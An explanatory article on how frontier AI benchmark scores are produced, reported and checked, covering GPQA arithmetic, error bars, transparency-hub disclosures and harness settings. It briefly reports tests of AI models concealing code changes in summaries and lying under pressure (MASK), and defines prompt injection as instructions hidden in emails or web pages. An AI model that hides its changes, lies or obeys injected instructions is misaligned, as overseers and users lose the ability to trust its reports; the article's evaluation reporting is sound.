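# Self-reported and third-party benchmark scores for frontier AI models, and how transparency hubs can make them checkable

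## What is a benchmark score, and who publishes it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A model's score on a benchmark is usually the percentage of tasks it completes correctly. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, publish a table of scores with each release, and buyers, regulators and researchers draw on those scores when deciding what a model is fit for. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) describes how these readers have to search leaderboards, model cards, benchmark papers and company blogs, where formats are inconsistent and details are missing.

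A benchmark score is self-reported, or first-party, when the company that built the model ran the test and published the result, and third-party when someone else ran the test. The two scores can differ for the same model on the same benchmark. For example, Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a science test, while Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, got 84.8%. To judge whether such a gap means anything, a reader has to know how each organization got its score.

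### From a question to a percentage

GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because the test is simple and most developers have reported a score on it. David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it consists of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with full web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

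OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out. The best result in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is now 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). The benchmark therefore does little to separate today's leading models, but the same arithmetic applies to its successors.

Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public collection of ready-to-run tests, includes a sample question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model has to pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, here by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, so only the largest option, 10⁻⁴, is large enough. The harness, the software that runs the test and scores the answers, puts the question in a prompt, in this version with an instruction to reply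 with the word "ANSWER" and one letter. It then compares the letter with the answer key and records a 1 for a match or a 0 otherwise.

No human reads the reply, so its format can affect the score. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and under that rule three older models scored between 13% and 15%, well below the rate expected from guessing.

The accuracy is the average of the ones and zeros. When Inspect Evals ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in December 2025, the model got 129 of the 198 questions right, or 65.2%. Each question is worth about half a percentage point.

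Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the effort level setting controls how much. A score is incomplete without its effort level, which can change the result a great deal. On FrontierCode Diamond, a programming test, Digital Applied (2026), a site that went through Anthropic's figures, puts the Claude Fable 5 family at roughly 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at the maximum. But on GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% with "Xhigh" effort and 96.1% with "Max".

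A model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so testers often ask several times and then have to choose how to combine the answers. Three rules are common:

- **pass@1** is the average success rate of a single attempt. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* shows the usual practice: five attempts at each of 198 questions, and the average over all 990 answers.
- **pass@k** is the share of questions with at least one right answer among k attempts.
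- **Majority voting** takes the model's most frequent answer to each question and grades only that.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of four multiple-choice questions.

| Question | Right attempts out of 5 | pass@1 | Majority vote of 5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | 9 of 20 | **45%** | **50%** | **75%** |

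The same twenty answers give 45%, 50% or 75%, depending on how they are scored. Pass@k is close to useless on a multiple-choice test, since a model that guesses blindly among four options has a 76% chance of picking the right one at least once in five tries. Pass@k makes more sense when one success is enough, as in programming with an automatic checker, or in security tests, where an attacker needs to get through only once.

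### How exact is the percentage?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its writers could have asked. Another draw of 198 would have produced a somewhat different percentage. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error, and for questions with right-or-wrong grading it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

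where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. For a model that scores 85% on GPQA Diamond, p(1 − p) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Dividing by 198 gives 0.000644, and the square root of that is 0.0254, or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the 85% stands for anything from about 80% to 90%. To halve that range, a tester would need four times as many questions.

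Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the standard error formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, a range that includes GPQA Diamond. In the extreme case, a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right has a standard error of zero, as if the score had no uncertainty.

Comparing two models is harder than measuring one. If both score around 85% and a reader has only the two percentages and their standard errors, the 95% interval on the difference is about 7 points either way. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, and when their results correlate at 0.5, a value he uses in an example, the interval shrinks to 5 points either way. That calculation requires each model's result on each question, or at least the correlation between the two models' results,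 and a launch table contains neither.

Running the test again helps less than one might expect. With K runs, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) splits into two parts:

variance = ( V_questions + V_runs / K ) / n

V_questions measures how much the model's chance of success varies from one question to the next. V_runs measures how much its result on a single question varies between attempts. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the V_runs part of the variance. Miller calculates that if the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per question cut the score's variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

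Repeating runs can help less on real tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two different prompts. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The models ran at a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are, and a higher one would leave more variation for repetition to remove. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, shows a similar split, with an error of 0.08 from run to run and 0.15 from the choice of questions on its own points scale.

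It is easy to mistakenly count repeated answers as new questions. Five runs of GPQA Diamond yield 990 answers, and using n = 990 in the standard error formula reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.1. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that the reduction would be the same if a model gave identical answers every time, even though the extra runs would add no information. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals calculated this way were about half as wide as they should be for predicting results on new problems. With correct intervals, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

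Someone checking a published score uses the same questions, so the choice of questions no longer adds uncertainty and only the variation between runs remains. If GPQA Diamond behaved like Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, that variation would be about 1.3 points for one run at 85%, and two single runs under identical settings would land within about 3.5 points of each other 19 times out of 20. This estimate is rough because it comes from another kind of test. Still, a rerun should come much closer to the original score than the 80-to-90 range suggests, and a larger gap points to a difference in the settings or the model.

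### From the percentage to the headline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable has safety restrictions for general use. Mythos lacks some of these restrictions and is available only to selected partners. Anthropic published the benchmark scores in its *System Card* (2026). A system card, or model card, is a long technical document that a developer publishes with a model, covering both capabilities and safety tests. The GPQA Diamond score was 94.1%, which the notes site jc-aiwiki describes as an average over five trials at maximum effort. With 198 questions per trial, that is about 932 correct answers out of 990.

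Anthropic's launch page also had a table comparing the two models with their rivals. Digital Applied notes that, with stated exceptions, the rivals' scores came from their developers' own cards. So even a company's own launch table is partly compiled from other developers' results, and its columns may come from different harnesses. Two days later Anthropic corrected its own card, changing "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and "max effort" to "high effort" for one test.

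By then people were repeating the scores, sometimes attributing the same score to different versions. A reader in the discussion under Hacker News' *System Card* listed the results by version and attributed the 94.1% to Mythos 5, while LM Market Cap, a site that ranks models, lists it under Fable 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering test, the same reader's list has 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5, but the news site The Decoder reported 80.3% for Fable 5. A difference of 0.3 points hardly matters, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another test in that list, the versions are 3.7 points apart, at 88.0% and 84.3%.

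Aggregators such as LM Market Cap and LLM Stats compile scores published elsewhere. LLM Stats' *GPQA* page shows how much these sites depend on developers. In June 2026 it covered 223 models, with 221 self-reported results and no verified ones. Evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and Epoch AI run the tests themselves. Epoch AI runs most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times and lets visitors read each answer and its grade. Epoch AI (2024) cited the field's frequent reliance on labs' own claims as a reason for opening its benchmarking hub. It also collects outside results, but keeps them in a separate table from its own runs.

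A score loses detail at each of these steps, usually the effort level and the number of trials first. Reuel and colleagues want every score to keep a record of its full path. In their example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as part of Artificial Analysis' collection.

### Who wrote it, who ran it, who paid and who published

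For every benchmark score, someone wrote the benchmark, someone ran it, someone paid and someone published the result. One organisation may do all four jobs, and everyday wording doesn't clearly distinguish them. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported new high scores on "a variety of third-party benchmarks" less than an hour after Anthropic announced the models in November. "Third-party" here means that outsiders wrote the tests, but not necessarily that they ran them, because a developer can run an outsider's benchmark itself.

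Anthropic regularly publishes scores for its own models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports how well its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 resists prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page for the model to obey. The chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts is 7.1%, down from 83.2% for the older Haiku 4.5. The security company Gray Swan created the benchmark with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, but the score is still self-reported because Anthropic reports the result as one of its own tests.

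An outsider can also run a test and the developer choose which results to publish. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, includes results of cyberattack exercises that the UK institute carried out. Mercor, a company with its own benchmarks, publishes the results itself. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also gives Fable 5 45.0%, plus or minus 4.1 points, on a test of office-type work by AI agents. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* includes FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition wrote and Artificial Analysis runs.

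Payment is the hardest of the four for outsiders to see, and most score tables have no column for it. Epoch AI says that philanthropic grants and donations cover most of its benchmarking, and that some projects have dedicated grants or are commissioned. Zhou and colleagues say they paid for every model call themselves.

The publisher of a benchmark score decides how much else readers see. A transparency hub is a public page or database that gathers disclosures about models and their test results. Anthropic's hub has an entry for each recent model. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model from September 2026, gives percentages for several safety tests, but its "Benchmarked Capabilities" field has no scores, only a reference to section 8 of the system card. Above that field, Anthropic describes the model as "strongest at well-scoped everyday tasks".

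## When do labs describe performance in words instead of scores?

As of 2 October 2026, the entries for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's hub don't list scores in the "Benchmarked Capabilities" field either. They give only the same pointer to section 8 of the system card. Visitors learn about each model's general performance mainly from a one-sentence description. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 its new leading model and adds that "early testers saw large jumps in performance on their most complex work". It calls Haiku 5.5 its "fastest, most capable small model".

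These qualitative claims describe performance in words, without a score. Anyone can look up the scores in the system card, but this takes some effort because section 8 is long. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic's corrections go as far as section 8.17.9. Visitors who read only the hub can't tell who the early testers were, what work they gave the model or how large a "large jump" is.

### Figures and words on one page

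Elsewhere on the hub, Anthropic publishes many figures, mostly in its summaries of safety tests. Its test of political even-handedness has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model grades whether the answers have similar depth and quality. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, and 99.0% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic gives the model standing instructions. The older Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% and 95.7%. Anthropic has released the test, so an outsider with access to both models could rerun it.

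Other results in the same entry are in words:

| Test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Result on the hub |
|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | 97.9% through the API, 99.0% on claude.ai |
| Admitting to hidden code changes when summarizing its work | 96.2% |
| Factual questions on 41 subjects, without web access | More right answers than Sonnet 5, and slightly more wrong ones |
| MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure | More honest than Opus 5.5, less honest than Sonnet 5 |
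| Three automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons | Close to Opus 5.5, and level with or above Sonnet 5 |

In its June entry for Sonnet 5, Anthropic gave the model's lying rate on MASK as 3.1% and listed rates from 4.4% to 13.3% for four other Claude models. For Sonnet 5.5, it gives only how the models rank, without their rates. If Anthropic measured both models the same way, Sonnet 5.5 lies more than 3.1% of the time, but the reader can't tell whether its rate is 4% or 12%.

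The risk summaries on Anthropic's transparency hub include a few capability scores. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test that Anthropic built from engineering problems its staff had solved, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0% on a protein-design test. So Anthropic has no general rule against publishing capability scores there.

### An index that outsiders cannot recompute

The hub also reports Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one number for overall capability. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic says only that it scored "well below" Opus 5.5.

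*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic adapted it from an index by Epoch AI. Both use item response theory, a technique from educational testing that places exam questions and exam takers on a common scale. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The calculation starts from a large table of known scores and searches for the values of C, D and a that fit all of them best. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, because the difficulty values link the tests to one another.

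An outsider would need that table to repeat the calculation. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of an earlier Claude model, notes that Anthropic used internal benchmarks as well as external ones. Anthropic's figures are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public index, and nobody outside the company has all the scores used to calculate them.

It is also hard to judge how much the 1.19-point gap between the two models matters. According to the same analysis, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year before progress sped up. If the scale hasn't changed since, the gap equals about four weeks of progress at that older pace. Epoch AI publishes ranges with its scores. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38, almost seven points wide. Anthropic's hub gives scores to two decimal places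 without a range. If those scores are similarly uncertain, a 1.19-point gap could easily be due to chance, although a comparison of two models on the same tests can be more precise than either model's own score.

### The hub in 2025

Anthropic also left out the scores in June 2025, when the hub covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It used the benchmark field to refer readers to the launch announcement. Referring them to the system card is an improvement, since a system card has more room to explain how a test worked.

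The page also mixed figures and words at that time. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 stopped 89% of prompt injection attacks with safeguards and 71% without them. It also reported that, in a trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, participants with help from Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13% and those with only basic internet resources scored 25% ± 13%. On cybersecurity, it wrote only that it believed the models did not have "catastrophically risky capabilities". The newer summaries occasionally mention a margin of error but don't give its size in the text.

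Some fields have since disappeared. The 2025 page listed where each model was available, what hardware Anthropic had trained it on and its knowledge cutoff. The entry for Opus 5, from July 2026, still has all three, but the entries for models released in September and October have none. The knowledge cutoff is the most useful of the three for checking a score, because if a benchmark came out before that date, its questions or answers may have been in the training data (known as contamination).

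### Kinds of qualitative claim

Launch announcements contain many more qualitative claims than the hub, and some are much easier to check than others.

The simplest kind is the superlative. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most intelligent and aligned system to date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). That compares the model only with OpenAI's earlier ones, so even a small improvement would make it true. Anthropic made a broader claim in its June launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, writing that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". To check that, a reader would need to know which tests count as cybersecurity and which rival models Anthropic had tried. The post's claim that Fable 5 is "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" is more precise because a reader can count the benchmarks where it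 leads, though Anthropic chose them. Such claims also go out of date quickly. In July Anthropic called Opus 5 the new state of the art on some coding and office-work tests.

When labs compare a model with an earlier one, they usually say whether it improved but not by how much. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 "with gains in various aspects of agentic coding", meaning programming that the model carries out over many steps by itself. Sometimes labs give a number that still doesn't show the size of the improvement. In the June post, Anthropic reports that letting a model save notes to files improved Fable 5's performance at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. But the post doesn't give either improvement, so the gains could have been one point for Opus 4.8 and three for Fable 5, or ten and thirty.

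Customer testimonials often sound the most concrete. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, and that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. This describes a real job, which benchmark scores rarely do, but the two months is an estimate because nobody did the job by hand. It is also only one job, and Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so readers can't tell how often similar jobs failed. Some endorsements contain nothing to test, even when they come from someone whose opinion carries some weight. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, an organization that evaluates models, comments that the model means the end of one era and the beginning of another.

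A demonstration proves that a model can do something at least once. Anthropic published a time-lapse video of Fable 5 finishing Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with a more helpful scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory). The video is good evidence that Fable 5 needs less help, but it doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, so it resembles a pass@k result with an unknown k.

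The remaining kind is the judgement that a model has not crossed a risk threshold. It has the largest consequences because developers use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 does not cross its threshold for automating AI research. One reason was the model's score of 55.8% on the internal engineering test, well below the 85% Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its research staff. Another was that Anthropic had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. To judge whether the model could help create new types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who probed the model and found that it struggled to produce original ideas.

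Anthropic bases much of its judgement about the smaller models on inference from Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher thresholds, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concludes that the smaller models don't reach the thresholds either. This is reasonable as long as the smaller models are also weaker in the capabilities that make a model dangerous. Anthropic reports one exception, in which Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences but struggled to turn those predictions into designs.

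Outsiders can see little of the evidence behind these judgements. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including internal test suites. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about it, but ordinary readers have only the published conclusion and Anthropic's stated reasons.

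### How common are launches without any scores?

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements for 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these releases, 112 were announced with at least one benchmark and 27 (19%) with none. The true share of models without published scores is probably lower, because the paper covers press releases and company blogs but not model cards, where some of the 27 may have had results. It also counts variants of a model as separate releases when the developer made separate claims about them, and a minor variant may get only a short announcement.

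The clearest case from 2026 is Grok 4.20, which xAI launched in February. AI Scroll's *Grok 4.20 Launches with Multi-Agent Architecture, but Where's the Performance Leap?* reported that xAI had released no official benchmarks with the model. AI Scroll is a minor site, so its report is weaker evidence than a statement from xAI would be. Google Cloud's product page, *Grok 4.20*, also describes the model in words, with "industry-leading inference speed" and "extremely low hallucination rates" (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact).

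Artificial Analysis later ran its own tests, and the results partly supported that description. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, a beta version of Grok 4.20 hallucinated less than any other model tested. On Artificial Analysis' overall index, it scored 48, six points above Grok 4 but nine below the leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. The description mentioned a real strength but left out the overall ranking. xAI may have withheld scores because they were unflattering, but a single launch isn't enough evidence to establish that.

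Other large developers usually publish some scores and leave gaps, so readers have to check whether each test has a result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi complained in November 2025 that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving the results. He also found several such cases in Anthropic's 150-page system card for Opus 4.5, though he much preferred it to Google's brief overview.

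### How many claims can outsiders verify?

*From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines whether outsiders can validate developers' claims using only what the developers released alongside them. Chaudhury used a six-field reproducibility rubric to assess 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable.

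Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were drawn at random from all such claims, the true share that an outsider can verify directly could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. At the upper end, an outsider still couldn't directly verify two thirds of claims.

The claims failed mainly for three reasons: ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and no access to what an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation. In the examples above, "large jumps in performance" is ambiguous, the Pokémon video comes without a number of attempts, and the capability index depends on internal benchmarks. A score can just as easily have the last two problems, so adding a number to a claim is not enough to make it verifiable. A developer can fix ambiguous wording in a few minutes, but giving outsiders access to a private test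 may mean that the developer can't use it again.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the same conference, Mahule graded 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. Mahule rated 38.1% of them as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies used different scales and documents, so the gap between 21% and 38.1% doesn't show that one group of developers is more open than another. Both studies found that only a minority of claims were verifiable or well supported.

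### Why use words at all?

One good reason to use words is that frontier models already score near the top of many benchmarks. A buyer learns almost nothing from another high score on GPQA Diamond, and the statement that Haiku 5.5 suits "high-volume work like summarization" may be more useful. Baack and colleagues also doubt that the scores in announcements are much better than words. They argue that developers use highlighted benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. However, developers already run harder tests, so they could replace an outdated benchmark with one of these and publish the score on the hub.

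Labs also describe performance in words for safety reasons, because a detailed account of which weapons-related tasks a model can do, and where it fails, could help someone misuse it. This probably explains why Anthropic neither names nor scores the three weapons-related tests in its Sonnet 5.5 entry. But publishing an overall percentage is much less dangerous than publishing the questions and answers. For its 2025 trial on acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic published both groups' scores and the uncertainty, but not the plans. Safety is also a weak reason to withhold scores for ordinary programming or office work.

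Companies give similar reasons for limiting access more generally. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) lists trade secrets, privacy and security as the common justifications. It adds that developers in a race may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that limited access makes this easier. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is protecting a real secret or hiding a poor result. Zvi said he understood why results were missing from the Opus 4.5 card, but he was frustrated by it.

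Anthropic says it wants the hub to turn technical assessments into "accessible highlights", and many visitors will not want a table of 40 benchmarks. A short text can serve these readers and still include the result. For example, Anthropic's summary of the even-handedness test explains in plain language what the test measures, then gives the model's score and the previous model's score. The same format would work for a programming test.

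Expert judgements are the hardest results to express as scores. If specialists conclude that a model lacks original ideas about weapons, a percentage would add little and might make the conclusion look more precise than it is. Readers could still judge the conclusion better if they knew how many specialists took part, how long they worked with the model and whether any disagreed.

### Making a vague claim checkable

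*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests three questions about any claim: What exactly is the claim? What did the developer test? What evidence is there that the test supports the claim?

The sentence about Opus 5.5, that early testers saw large jumps in performance on their most complex work, answers none of them fully. A checkable version might read as follows, with invented figures:

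> In August 2026, 12 companies gave the new model and its predecessor the same 300 tasks from their own records. Each task had taken an employee more than a day. Both models ran at high effort, with the same tools and one attempt per task. Engineers who did not know which model had done the work decided whether to accept it. They accepted 183 results from the new model and 144 from its predecessor. On 66 tasks they accepted only the new model's result, and on 27 only its predecessor's. The companies have released 200 of the tasks, with both models' work and the engineers' decisions.

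"Large jumps" has become a rise from 48% to 61%, and readers can decide for themselves whether 13 points is large. "Most complex work" now means tasks that took a person more than a day. The last two counts allow the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √( 66 + 27 − (66 − 27)² / 300 ) / 300 ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 19 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because tasks from the same company tend to resemble one another.

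A sceptic could still object that the developer picked 12 friendly companies, or that a day's work is easier at one company than at another. These objections are specific, and the released tasks would help settle the second. Many customers would refuse to release their tasks, often for good reasons. The developer could then publish everything else, and outsiders could check the arithmetic but not repeat the test.

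## How much do the choice of benchmark and the test settings change a score?

A developer that publishes scores chooses which benchmarks to show and how to run them. Even when made honestly, either choice can change a model's score by more than the gap between it and its rivals.

### Which benchmarks reach the announcement

Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements they studied. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%. Any two announcements may therefore share few benchmarks.

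Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. xAI listed it under "Coding" for one model and under "Cost-efficient Intelligence" for another.

Companies now write many of these tests. Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% work in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares are 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers had at least partly written 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and just over half of those 36 date from 2025. The data cover one year of announcements, so they can compare newer benchmarks with older ones but can't show how developers' habits changed. They also leave out any academic test that developers had stopped using by 2025.

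Choosing which benchmark results to publish after seeing them makes a model look better than it is, even if every published score is correct. Suppose a developer tests its new model and an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. One model will still lead on each benchmark by chance, typically by 2.5 points if the benchmarks are about the size of GPQA Diamond and the developer compares the models question by question. If the developer publishes only the five results that most favor its model, that model will lead by about 3 points on average and by almost 5 points in the best result.

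Rerunning those five rows would not expose the problem, because a rerun uses the same questions the model happened to do well on. An outsider would need to see the other 15 rows, or at least know that they exist. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that announcements reflect everything developers test internally, but outsiders can't measure how much is missing.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to change which benchmarks they report. Old tests become too easy for newer models, and 71.9% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were no more than about three years old. But dropping a benchmark has the same effect on the overall results whether the developer drops it because the score looks bad or because it looks uninteresting.

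### Settings on a question-and-answer test

GPQA came with code for running it, but testers now usually write their own version inside a larger harness. Epoch AI compared several public versions and found that they differ in their instructions and default temperature. EleutherAI's version uses a temperature of 0, with instructions to think step by step. One OpenAI version uses 0.5, with instructions to end with a line in a fixed format, and another uses 1.0, with instructions to give only the answer's letter.

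Changing the prompt or temperature had little measurable effect on a recent model's score. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings, so a test with 198 questions can't show that the prompt or temperature caused the differences.

Older models were more sensitive to test settings. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8% with EleutherAI's. For Mistral-7B, another early model, changing only the prompt template moved the MMLU score by up to 24.6 points.

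Harnesses also differ in how they identify a model's answer. Suppose a model reasons well about a GPQA question but ends by hedging between two options. One of OpenAI's harnesses searches the reply for a letter and records a 0 when it finds none. EleutherAI's harness can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without using a written reply, so it may well record a 1.

For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the hosting company can matter more than the prompt. Epoch AI tested several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else fixed, and every model's score varied by host. Many of the differences came from faults in the service, such as hosts rejecting requests when they were busy or returning empty or incomplete replies. The effort setting for gpt-oss never reached Amazon's service from OpenRouter, which relayed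 the requests, so the model did equally well at all three effort levels.

Faults were more common with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators, who want to test models as soon as they come out. Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which makes the differences between hosts look larger than a careful tester would find. It normally resolves such errors before publishing its own scores.

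Another setting is the limit on how much a model may write, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly, and several hosts allow fewer. If a host cuts off the reply before the model gives the letter of its final answer, the answer scores 0, however good the reasoning was.

### Settings on an agent test

In an agent test, the model works on a computer over many steps, so there are more settings and more ways for a run to go wrong. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 software problems that has flaws. By chance alone, the score for the same model in the same scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A single pair of runs therefore can't establish a smaller effect.

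**Scaffold.** The scaffold controls the model's tools, its memory and what happens after an error. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the standard scaffold. The SWE-bench Pro figures come from a vendor's leaderboard, so other settings may have differed too.

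Some reported effects are even larger, but they come from small tests. On a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold option cut GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400 on tau-bench, where the model acts as a customer-service agent. The drop was four tasks out of 15, and chance could account for about two of them.

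Some API formats can't carry everything a model needs, such as its earlier reasoning. MiniMax (2025) reported that its M2 model scored 87 on Tau²-bench, a newer version of tau-bench, when the software passed its earlier reasoning back to it at each turn, and 64 when the software discarded that reasoning. The gap was 12.6 points on a web-research test and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

MiniMax, quoted in Willison (2025), blames OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which has no way to send the reasoning back to the model. Testers like this format because almost every host accepts it. MiniMax was measuring its own model and has an interest in explaining away low third-party scores, but anyone with access to the model can check the claim by running it with and without the reasoning sent back. OpenAI reports a smaller effect for its own models, a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using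 its newer API.

OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70.0%. On the full set, its score could range from 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems to 71.4% if it solved them all. Readers can work out this range only if the developer says how many problems it left out.

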